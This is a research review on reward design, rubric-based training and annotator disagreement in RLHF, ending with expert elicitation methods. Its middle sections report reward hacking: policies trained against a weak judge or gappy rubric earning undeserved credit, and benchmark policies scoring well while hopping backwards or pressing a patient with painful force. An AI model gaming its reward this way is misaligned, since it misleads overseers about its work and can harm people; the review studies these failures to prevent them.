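All eight teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had used trial and error, which probably helped. The researchers saw no blatant loopholes, such as cars circling to collect points for progress, and suspect that designers had noticed and fixed them. But a designer who only watches the car drive won't discover that it could crash far too often and still get an acceptable score.

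Knox and colleagues recommend keeping the reward that defines the goal separate from any bonus that helps the agent learn. Designers can tune the bonus freely, but they should change the goal only if what they saw has changed their understanding of what they want.

### Putting the reward in front of revealing cases

If designers miss mistakes because they test the wrong situations, a tool can suggest better ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a tool that treats a reward as evidence of what the designer wants, assuming only that it leads to good behaviour in the situations already tried. Many other rewards would also lead to good behaviour there, so the tool searches for a new situation that would best distinguish between them and prompts the designer to revise the reward for it. In the food-and-water task, rewards that give similar results for neighbouring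 corners can give different results for opposite ones, so a tool like this would tend to suggest opposite corners.

He and Dragan asked 14 robotics experts from their own university to tune the reward for a simulated car that had to merge into another lane. Over four rounds, the experts revised the reward using situations that a tool proposed, random ones, or those with the closest obstacles and traffic. On new roads, the car broke the fewest rules, such as those against collisions and leaving the track, when the experts had used the tool's situations. Difficult-looking situations were often less useful because earlier revisions had already dealt with them. Some of the tool's best proposals exposed near misses that broke no rule.

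Nobody knew the experts' true preferences, so the researchers could count only violations of seven rules they had written themselves. The tool also needs a simulator and a realistic range of situations to choose from. The software finds cases the person has not covered, and the person decides what should happen in them, much as the robot Simon asked its teachers about the combinations they had missed.

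Another frustration is that a change to the reward that fixes one situation often breaks another. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018) addressed this by letting people write a separate reward for each situation. Software then inferred a single reward under which the resulting behaviour would be good in all of them. If a room contains no vase, the reward for that room gives little information about how far a robot arm should stay from vases, but the software can learn this from a different room.

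In tests with a grid and a simulated robot arm, this took people 51% less time on average than writing one reward for everything. It also reduced regret, the shortfall from the best achievable score in new situations, by 70%. The method helped most when each situation involved three or four of the five relevant features. When every situation involved all five, people had to consider them all at once anyway, and the two methods did about equally well.

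The participants were online workers who saw the desired behaviour and had to find weights that reproduced it. Like the experts on the grid, they didn't have to decide what they wanted. Both studies therefore show that people need help translating a goal into a reward, and that they can get this help and still make the final decision.

### Checking a reward against comparisons

Designers can also test a reward against judgments that people find easier to make. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a score for this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. A person ranks some examples of behaviour, and the reward ranks the same examples. If neither ranking has ties, the score is

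(pairs ranked the same way − pairs ranked the opposite way) / all pairs.

It runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

In one of their examples, a driving reward gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A car that crashes on 10% of its trips earns 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, so it ranks above a parked car. A person would probably prefer the parked car. If the person and the reward agree on the other five of the six possible pairs, the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. The score shows that something is wrong, but not how serious it is. This reward ranks driving above staying parked at any crash rate below one in six, yet the score would also be 0.67 if the single disagreement were trivial.

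Eleven practitioners chose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water task. They picked the better reward 65% of the time when they saw only the numbers in each reward, and 93% when they also saw the score. Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, then asked 11 practitioners to tune eight reward weights for landing a simulated spacecraft. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time if the practitioner had seen the score, and 20% if not.

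The second result comes from six people with the score and five without, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger. It is interesting because both groups could already see how their reward scored the two examples in each pair, and the score mainly summarised this. Both groups were also trying to match someone else's preferences, and a high score would have been misleading if the comparisons recording those preferences had been wrong.

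People who have comparisons good enough to check a reward could learn the reward from those comparisons instead of writing it by hand. Muslimani and colleagues went on to do this, partly because designers who had the score still adjusted their weights 44 times on average. Writing the reward by hand still has the advantage that other people can read a formula with eight named weights and object to it.

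### Handing the writing to a language model

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. They write several rewards as code, train a policy on each, and revise the best one based on the results. *A BIRD's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares such systems, reports that the rewards they write typically perform far better than those written by people. In one round of a button-pressing task, a model wrote eight rewards, and the policies trained on them succeeded between 0% and 89% of the time.

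The person then supplies only a description of the task and a way to judge success, and either can be wrong. Two of the researchers watched policies from a humanoid robot benchmark. Nine of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the maximum score, and both researchers found all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote simple scripts that hopped backwards or rocked in place, and these scored about as well, so the benchmark's own rewards for walking and crawling were at fault. A policy for scratching a simulated patient's itch scored well while pressing on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

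Two raters are too few to show how common such failures are, but hopping backwards is clearly not what people mean by walking. The raters also agreed more about whether a policy had completed its task than about whether it had done so naturally. That makes naturalness, the missing requirement, harder for a person or a model to write down.

### What happens when a policy trains against a rubric

Rubrics let people state criteria in ordinary language. A judge, usually another language model, marks each criterion as met or not. As *Rubric Dropout* (2026) sets out, the reward is the weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight:

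R = (w₁s₁ + … + w_K s_K) / (w₁ + … + w_K)

Each s is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a patient asks about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure medicine, and a doctor writes three criteria for grading the answer: it warns that ibuprofen can raise blood pressure (weight 5), mentions the risk to the kidneys (3) and suggests asking a pharmacist (2). An accurate answer that leaves out the pharmacist scores 0.8. An answer that covers all three points but adds an invented safe dose scores 1, because the doctor didn't think to write a criterion against invented doses, despite never approving of them.

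Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, separated mistakes by the judge from gaps in the rubric. They trained a small language model on medical and scientific questions, using either a weak or a strong judge. To detect the judge's mistakes, they had three leading models apply the same rubrics. At regular intervals, they calculated the share of criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met but all three leading models rejected.

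| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the policy was mostly learning to get credit it didn't deserve by the end of training. The same pattern appeared on a separate medical benchmark, where the policy improved for 200 training steps and then lost a quarter of its gain.

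The judges made three types of mistakes about equally often. They gave full credit when a response met only part of a criterion, credited claims that the response only implied, or accepted something related in place of what the criterion required. Both judges made these mistakes in nearly the same proportions. People who write rubrics could probably prevent some of these mistakes by splitting any criterion that contains "and", but this wouldn't help with requirements they forgot to include.

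Those omissions mattered even with the strong judge. Judges preferred the trained model to the original when they used the rubric, but preferred the original when they judged overall quality without it. Training had made answers more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The improvement was mostly on criteria that required something to be present, as all three of the doctor's did.

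The judges without a rubric were also language models, and the research on user complaints showed that such judges can miss what a person wanted. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't compare rubrics by different writers either, so their result doesn't show whether experts would leave fewer gaps. Experts should be better at listing what a good answer needs, but listing everything that could be wrong with a bad one is much harder, and a policy in training will keep producing new flaws.

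Two recent methods make a given rubric harder to exploit. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses fixed program checks where possible and shows the judge only the evidence that each criterion requires. *Rubric Dropout* leaves out criteria at random during training. Neither method adds requirements that the rubric's author never thought of. *MetaRubric* (2026) comes closer to doing this by revising the rubric during training in response to what the policy produces. People also revise their criteria when they see new answers, which raises the question of who should decide on the revisions.

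### Criteria that change as people grade

Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine developers of language-model software set criteria for a simple task, in which a model had to extract up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets and describe them. Participants could write criteria or edit ones that a language model suggested. They then graded outputs with thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the study's software looked for automatic checks that matched their grades.

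Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing kinds of bad output they hadn't expected. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them began by failing any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the answers varied, they accepted answers in which most of the items were proper nouns. People need criteria to grade outputs but work out those criteria partly by grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

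Drift makes it risky to write a rubric before looking at any outputs. The two participants who graded some outputs first found this very useful. Another participant, who had not done so, said everybody should have to look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. The experts in the Vanguard project also graded examples before the researchers drew up the criteria.

Seeing examples doesn't remove every ambiguity. All nine participants had a criterion against hashtags. One didn't want the model to extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The software gave both the same check, which looked for the # character and so matched only the second person's grades. Even trained coders can read the same written criteria very differently. In *CALICO* (Yuan, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two trained coders applied one codebook and agreed on only 34.8% of their labels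 for intimacy.

### Is drift a mistake or a discovery?

When people change their minds, their criteria can move closer to the intended reward or further from it. The person who hadn't thought about hashtags discovered that the rule had two possible meanings and had to choose one. Here, as with the user who misjudged their own limit for bluntness, the reaction to real examples is the better guide to what the person wants.

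The change from "all" to "most" proper nouns is harder to interpret. The participants may have realised that their original rule was needlessly strict, or they may have got used to a mediocre model and lowered their standards. Shankar and colleagues describe people reinterpreting criteria to fit the model's behaviour, which is compatible with both explanations. Their study had no independent measure of what the participants wanted, and it followed nine people for at most 40 minutes on a task the researchers had supplied.

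An experiment could help separate what people learn about the task from the effect of the order in which they see examples. One group would see mostly good outputs first and another mostly bad ones, and then both would see the rest. If the groups ended up with similar criteria, they would probably have learned something about the task. If the group that started with bad outputs remained more lenient, its criteria would partly reflect the order of the examples.

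Drift is a problem for a reward model even when every change improves the criteria. Suppose someone rejects 50 answers under a strict rule, then relaxes the rule and accepts 50 similar ones. A model trained on all 100 labels will learn that such answers are acceptable half the time, which matches neither rule. The person needs to be able to regrade the first 50. Several of Shankar's participants did change earlier grades and were glad that they could.

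Asking annotators to be consistent can make this worse. One participant twice gave a bad grade to an output that didn't seem bad, just to match earlier grades. The resulting labels look more reliable, but they preserve the criteria the person held when they had seen the fewest examples. A safer rule would let annotators change a criterion at any time, as long as they record the reason and apply the new version to a fixed set of earlier answers. If their only reason is that "the model usually does this," the old criterion should probably stay.

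## Does more discretion make annotators less consistent with one another?

Shankar and colleagues observed criteria drift within individual people. A reward model usually learns from many people, who may also differ from one another. Annotators agree less when they have more discretion to apply their own judgment. Whether this harms the reward depends on why they disagree.

### Three kinds of inconsistency

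Suppose two annotators compare a short answer with a long one and pick different winners. One may have answered carelessly and would choose differently tomorrow. They may both be trying to pick the more helpful answer but understand "helpful" differently. Or they may understand the question the same way but want different things from a chatbot. The first two causes of disagreement are errors, unless the annotator who would choose differently tomorrow has learned something in the meantime. The third isn't an error, because each label correctly reflects what that annotator wants.

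People's preferences are less consistent over time than developers tend to assume. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own past questions, with one reply in each pair drawing on personal information about them. Ten people judged 75 of these pairs again three days later and preferred the same reply in only 68% of them. They repeated their choice in 74% of the pairs where they had first called one reply much better, and in 59% where they had called it slightly better.

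This limits how much agreement to expect between different people. If someone agrees with their own earlier choice 68% of the time, two people with identical preferences would also agree only about 68% of the time. Casper and colleagues report agreement of 63% to 77%, and most of the disagreement could therefore come from individuals answering inconsistently. Ten people answering personal questions are a poor guide to RLHF in general, but a developer who never asks anyone the same question twice can't rule out this explanation.

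Annotators may answer narrower questions more consistently. Annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again with the responses in reverse order. They gave exactly the same rating in 19 of 24 cases for meaning, 18 for form and 16 for overall similarity.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found much larger swings in existing datasets. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers argue that people often have no real preference about such a reply and give a number because the task requires one. Another person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These are extreme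 cases, but the same person's scores differed by at least 15 points for about 20% of the near-identical pairs in that dataset.

Removing the least consistent annotators can shift the ratings in one direction as well as reduce noise. In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful prompts were, the more consistent half gave ratings 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the labels towards leniency. The scale itself may explain some of the difference, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, filtering on consistency might remove lenient people as well as careless ones. Nobody has yet shown that this filtering produces a better reward model.

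Repeated questions also can't reveal that annotators understand the criteria differently. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another, and both may apply their own meaning consistently. To detect the difference, a developer has to ask them what they took the word to mean or look for patterns across many of their answers.

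### Inviting judgment or imposing a standard

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish descriptive instructions, which invite annotators to give their own views, from prescriptive instructions, which ask them to apply one standard set out in guidelines. They randomly assigned 60 people to three groups of 20, and everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

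| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa is low in the first group because roughly four fifths of the labels were in the same category, so chance agreement was about 67%. The observed agreement of 73.9% was only slightly higher.

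The third group is the most informative. The researchers told its members to apply criteria instead of their feelings, but they agreed with one another no more than people who were asked for their feelings. Annotators have discretion wherever the guidelines don't settle a case, whether or not anyone intended it.

No guidelines can settle every case. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, give the example of a user who feels tired and asks a chatbot for advice. The chatbot should be accurate, refer people to experts and avoid causing anxiety, but these principles lead to different replies, so the annotator has to decide which matters most. Judges also have to weigh conflicting principles, but other courts can review their decisions. Annotators usually record only their choice, with no reasons for anyone to review. In two safety datasets, Buyl and colleagues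 found that annotators often used their discretion arbitrarily.

Detailed guidelines can greatly reduce disagreement without making the labels right. A guideline that classed every post longer than 100 characters as hateful would produce almost perfect agreement.

### Biases from instructions and biases from individuals

Instructions can also introduce errors that annotators would not otherwise have made. *Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 datasets for which workers had written questions or other text after seeing a few examples. The most common word pattern in each dataset's examples appeared, on average, in 73% of the examples and 61% of what workers then wrote. In one dataset, about 36% of the examples began with "What is the name", and so did about 59% of the questions workers wrote.

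To check whether the pattern simply reflected what the task required, Parmar and colleagues compared data collected with and without examples for two of the datasets. The dominant pattern was much rarer without examples. The pattern also affected what models learned. Smaller models trained only on text that followed the pattern scored an average of 55.9 on test items that followed it and 42.2 on others. Training on all the data narrowed the gap to four points, and larger models showed smaller gaps under both conditions.

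These workers were allowed to write whatever they liked, but the examples still made their work more alike. Hiring more workers wouldn't remove this bias, because they would all see the same examples. Parmar and colleagues suggest giving each worker a different random sample from a growing pool of examples, which would at least stop everyone from copying the same few.

Annotators who write their own examples also bring individual habits to the data. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied three datasets in which a few people had written most of the examples. They trained a model to predict who had written each example. Its F1 scores for the five most productive writers were between 0.76 and 0.91 in a dataset of common-sense questions, but below 0.5 in a much larger dataset with 380 writers.

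A model that recognises writers can learn their habits instead of the task. On one set of science questions, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower for writers the model hadn't trained on than for a random selection of questions. The new writers' questions might have been harder, so the researchers left each of the most productive writers out of training in turn, then added back a few of that writer's questions. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in this dataset and the common-sense one, but barely changed in the largest.

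These were question-answering and reasoning tasks, but a reward model could fail in a similar way if annotators write or edit responses. If one careful annotator writes many of the winning answers and likes to open with a one-line summary, the reward model may learn to reward the summary. Using more writers should reduce the effect of such habits, but it helps much less with habits that all the writers got from the instructions, so some disagreement in style is worth accepting for the sake of variety.

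### What pooling does to real disagreement

Suppose 60% of annotators value response A at 1 and response B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. The average value is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 10 = 4 for B. But A wins 60% of the comparisons, so a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on them scores A higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, and a policy that maximises this reward will always produce A.

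More careful annotators would have solved the problem in the similar example from Casper and colleagues. In this case, every annotator has judged correctly, and the error comes from combining their answers.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) treats this as a case of hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but is missing from the reward model's input. The paper imagines a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Training on pooled comparisons teaches the chatbot to leave out the grants, even though they matter enormously to its low-income users.

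They prove that, with enough data on randomly chosen pairs, the reward model ranks responses by Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by its average chance of beating the others. One consequence is that the choice of pairs can change the winner. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. The average win rates are:

- A: (60% + 60%) / 2 = 60%
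- B: (40% + 100%) / 2 = 70%
- C: (40% + 0%) / 2 = 20%

B now wins, although A still beats B in 60% of direct comparisons and everyone thinks C is worse than B. Annotators who can add responses to the pool can therefore change the ranking of the existing responses, even without meaning to.

Pooling still produces a reward model that ranks responses by their average value if the differences between people act like random noise that is independent and equally large for every response. But Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that when each person simply picks what they prefer, no method can guarantee this ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. In the first example, if the 40% valued B at 1.1 instead of 10, they would make the same choices and the data would be identical. But B's average value would be 0.44, and A would be the better response.

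Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to numerical ratings, which record how much people care, would recover the average. This is an argument for giving annotators more control over the form of their response, but it assumes that a 10 from one person means the same as a 10 from another. Ratings also let people exaggerate deliberately, and the "Hello" scores suggest that some ratings mean very little.

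### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer who can't collect reliable ratings can at least find out where annotators' answers conflict. In distributional preference learning, the reward model predicts a spread of scores for each response instead of one score. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B becomes

Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

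where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Responses that divide people should get a larger σ.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the idea on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores when the reward model trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, and 77% when it trained on harmlessness comparisons alone. When it trained on both, without labels to tell them apart, the figure fell to 53%, so the method could detect that the data mixed two standards.

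They then scored each response near the bottom of its spread, which penalises responses that might be very bad by one of the standards. On prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safety training, an ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply higher 25% of the time. A distributional model with this cautious scoring did so 13% of the time, and its accuracy at judging helpfulness was only two points lower.

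Penalising divisive responses makes more sense for questions of safety than for questions of taste. Information about Pell Grants also divides people, so the penalty could make the chatbot even less likely to mention them. A wide spread in judgments also doesn't show why people disagree, since it can come from careless answers, different readings of the criteria or different values.

### How much disagreement is real?

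Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses. Annotators disagreed substantively about the winner on 39% of pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers sorted a sample of these disagreements by cause, allowing more than one cause for each. Length contributed to about 40% of the sampled disagreements, an ambiguous request to about 20%, and errors in a response to 14% in one dataset and 24% in the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements reflect individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes.

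That is plausible, but the method can't establish it. If one response is much longer than the other, a disagreement will look like a dispute about length even if one annotator was barely reading. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) acknowledges a similar limit in a hate-speech dataset with three annotators per post, where a two-to-one split could mean one person misread the post.

Zhang and colleagues have firmer evidence that reward models mishandle pairs on which annotators disagree. If people are evenly split, the two responses should get nearly equal scores. But standard reward models scored them about as far apart as when annotators agreed, even when trained on every individual label and not just the majority's. A version that predicted a spread of scores was better at identifying the contested pairs.

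Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not, instead of picking the best one. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses, judged by three people. On 79% of the prompts, at least two responses won majority approval, which the researchers take as evidence that picking one winner discards valid answers. For example, a person asked when Malaysia became independent might reasonably accept either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when it joined with other territories to form Malaysia.

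The 79% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Participants accepted 65% of responses. If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted any given response 72% of the time, and at least two of the three responses on about 80% of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence that several answers were valid. A reward model can also give two good answers similar scores, so it doesn't have to reject the second-best one.

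Developers could learn more from data they already collect if they kept each annotator's labels separate, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. If they also repeated some questions, they could estimate how often annotators change their own answers and whether the remaining disagreements between annotators follow a pattern.

### Closer contact with developers

Developers can talk to their annotators instead of writing longer guidelines. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators at IBM over about a year. Seven internal annotators could message the researchers and meet them on video calls. Forty external annotators could communicate with the researchers only through a representative of their vendor. Both groups wrote long conversations to test a chatbot that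 answers from documents, and corrected its replies.

In a pilot, both groups wrote conversations that were too easy. After the researchers gave feedback, the internal group's conversations drew on an average of 17.1 different passages, compared with 7.3 for the external group. Reviewers accepted 87% of the internal group's conversations and 69% of the external group's, even though the supplier had already rejected 309 of the external group's 800.

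The similar start suggests that feedback made a difference, but this wasn't a controlled experiment. IBM paid internal annotators by the hour and external ones per accepted conversation, and paying per conversation rewards speed. The internal annotators also had more experience, and they reviewed both groups' work. The external group produced more conversations and a wider variety of questions, so Rosenthal and colleagues recommend having external annotators write the conversations and internal ones review them.

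This kind of contact lets annotators question the instructions, and the researchers used the internal group's comments to improve their guidelines. It also teaches annotators what the developers want. The acceptance rates measure how well annotators learned this, which is useful only if the developers want the right thing.

### Whose standard do annotators agree on?

Tight instructions can produce agreement by replacing the annotators' standards with the developer's. Suppose users are evenly split over whether a chatbot should give long answers. Annotators drawn from those users would agree about half the time. If the developer then instructs them to prefer the shorter answer, agreement might rise to 95%, but the reward would still be wrong for half the users, and the developer would no longer see the disagreement that could have revealed this.

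Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that whether inconsistency among annotators matters depends on their role. They may be extending the developers' judgments to more cases, providing evidence about something the developers don't know, or exercising authority as representatives of the public. High agreement is a sensible goal when annotators are extending the developers' judgments or providing evidence about facts. It is the wrong goal when their role is to show what a varied population wants or to decide on its behalf.

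Projects have differed in how much discretion they give annotators. OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, that "we are aligning to our preferences". They favoured annotators who agreed with their own labels at least 75% of the time, and answered questions about difficult cases in a chat room. For its helpful and harmless assistant, Anthropic mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and didn't select them for agreement. High agreement among OpenAI's annotators could therefore show that they had learned the researchers' standard, whereas among Anthropic's crowdworkers it would have been evidence that people had independently reached the same judgments.

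However, loose instructions don't guarantee that labels reflect annotators' own standards. Coyne points out that people told only to check that an answer is "helpful, truthful, and harmless" may interpret the task differently, with some applying their own values and others trying to predict the company's policy. The resulting labels represent neither the developer nor the public. Röttger and colleagues note that written guidelines at least let outsiders see the standard and object to it.

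Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role for each. For two answers about taking ibuprofen with blood-pressure medicine, a developer could have pharmacists check the doses against a detailed guideline, then look again wherever the pharmacists disagreed. Patients could then say which explanation they found clearer, without a guideline, and the developer would record how they split instead of trying to make them agree.

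## What does research on expert elicitation say about how much freedom to give experts?

Governments and companies often need to answer a factual question before anyone has the data, such as how far melting ice sheets will raise the sea. They then turn to expert elicitation, which *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) describes as drawing out what experts know about an uncertain quantity and expressing it as probabilities. Researchers in this field have long argued about which choices to leave to the experts, and they can sometimes check who was right because the questions have right answers.

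### Four protocols

In a Delphi study, experts answer privately, see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. They repeat this for several rounds without speaking to one another. The original aim was consensus, which studies have defined as anything from 51% to 80% agreement. A newer version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the answers.

SHELF, the Sheffield elicitation framework, also starts with private estimates. A facilitator then leads a discussion of the differences, and the group tries to agree on a single answer. If it can't, the experts consider how a rational, impartial observer would sum up their views.

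In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts investigate the question alone, give a private estimate, discuss everyone's estimates and then give a second private estimate. The analyst combines the second estimates, usually by averaging them, so the experts don't have to agree.

In Roger Cooke's classical model, experts independently answer the main questions along with test questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. A formula then gives more weight to the experts who did well on the test questions.

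| Protocol | What experts decide | What the protocol fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | Their estimates, and whether to revise them | No discussion; experts see only a summary of the group's answers |
| SHELF | Their first estimates, and jointly the final one | Private estimates first, then a facilitated search for consensus |
| IDEA | Both estimates, and what to say in the discussion | The order of the steps, and private final estimates |
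| Cooke | Their estimates | The percentiles, the test questions and the weighting formula |

Under all four, experts can say what they like about the quantity but don't decide what the question means. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) reports that writing clear questions usually takes more time and effort than anything else. Annotators who must work out what "helpful" means themselves get much less of this preparation.

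Some freedom over the form of the answer seems to help. In Cooke's method, all experts give the same percentiles, usually the 5th, 50th and 95th. In IDEA studies, they often instead give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the range contains the truth. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, cite evidence that people are less overconfident when they can choose the confidence level themselves.

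### Scoring an expert

The three points divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert's probabilities are right, the truth should fall into these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Cooke's calibration score measures how far the results depart from this. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the test statistic as

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ),

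where N is the number of test questions, pₖ is the expected share of answers in bin k, and sₖ is the actual share. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a T at least this large by chance, according to a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

Suppose an expert gives a range for each of 20 test questions, and 8 of the true values fall outside the expert's ranges, four above and four below. Of the other 12, six are above the expert's 50% points and six are below.

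| | Below the 5% point | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above the 95% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Actual | 4 | 6 | 6 | 4 |

Then T = 40 × [2 × 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.05) + 2 × 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.45)], or about 12.5, and the score is about 0.006. If only four true values had fallen outside the range, two on each side, the score would have been 0.62.

An expert's weight is proportional to this score multiplied by a measure of how informative the ranges are, which is higher for narrow ranges and varies much less than the score. If the expert who missed eight were twice as informative as the one who missed four, their weights would be in the ratio 0.012 to 0.62, so the expert who missed eight would get about 2% of the total. Analysts often also set a cut-off below which an expert gets no weight.

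Cooke and colleagues found that most experts score badly, with about three quarters of 530 experts scoring below 0.05. Some may have guessed consistently too high or too low, but overconfidence is a common problem. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study of contaminated food, notes that the least accurate experts typically give the narrowest ranges. Experts who give the narrowest ranges may therefore deserve the least weight.

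Seniority is a poor guide too. *Palliative Non-Operative Management in Geriatric Hip Fracture Patients* describes a panel of nine in which only two people, both surgical residents (doctors still in training), scored above 0.05. Together they received 93% of the weight. There were only 14 test questions, so luck could have played a part.

The score can also be unfair when the test questions are related. If eight questions ask about terrorist attacks in eight regions in the same year, one global surge could make an expert wrong on all of them. Calleo estimates that the 21 test questions in a study of political violence contained only about as much information as 11 independent ones. If the 20 questions in the example were related to the same degree, T would fall by about half and the score would rise from 0.006 to about 0.1. Even after Calleo's correction, the political violence panel as a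 whole looked poorly calibrated.

### Does weighting by performance work?

Analysts rarely learn the true answers to their real questions, so researchers usually evaluate the weights on held-out test questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and compared the results on the other 20%. Performance weighting beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the later analysis by Cooke and colleagues.

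Those wins came from narrower ranges. The average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. This tradeoff may satisfy a decision-maker who wants a usable range, but not one who mainly fears surprises.

Critics have found weaker support for performance weighting. Colson and Cooke describe an early test by Clemen, who left out one test question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the prediction for the missing question. Performance weighting did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng later applied the same test to 40 studies and found no significant difference.

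Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Removing a question favours the experts who did badly on it, and the analyst then tests the combined forecast on that same question. Suppose one expert says that a coin lands heads 80% of the time and another says 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, they deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast for tails is 50%. If the analyst leaves out one of the tails, the first expert looks four times as credible as the second, and the combined forecast for the missing tail drops to 32%.

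This objection to the critics' test is good but not decisive. Colson and Cooke judged the winners with the same scoring formula that set the weights. Many studies also had only about ten test questions, which left two for the comparison. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a calculation by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

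A different measure suggests that most of the benefit comes from asking experts how uncertain they are. Cooke and colleagues compared three ways to get a single best estimate. Averaging the experts' own best estimates gave errors 1.46 times as large as combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median, and 1.65 times as large as doing the same with performance weights. Errors with equal weights were therefore only about 13% larger than with performance weights (1.65/1.46 = 1.13), even though the researchers set and tested the weights on the same questions, which favors performance weights.

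How strongly experts are weighted by performance also matters. In Calleo's simulations, weights proportional to performance reduced a standard measure of error by 13% to 19% compared with equal weights. The usual "optimised" weights, which put nearly all the weight on one or two experts, ranged from 6% better to 1% worse than equal weights. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, McBride and colleagues, found a slight improvement from performance weights in a forecasting tournament, but it wasn't statistically significant.

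Experts do differ in skill. Cooke and colleagues created artificial experts by shuffling answers among the members of each panel. If differences in scores were only luck, real panels should have looked like shuffled ones. In 42 of 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than a typical shuffled panel's, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. But an individual's skill is hard to measure with so few questions, so equal weights are a sensible default, with moderate adjustments where the evidence about individuals is strong.

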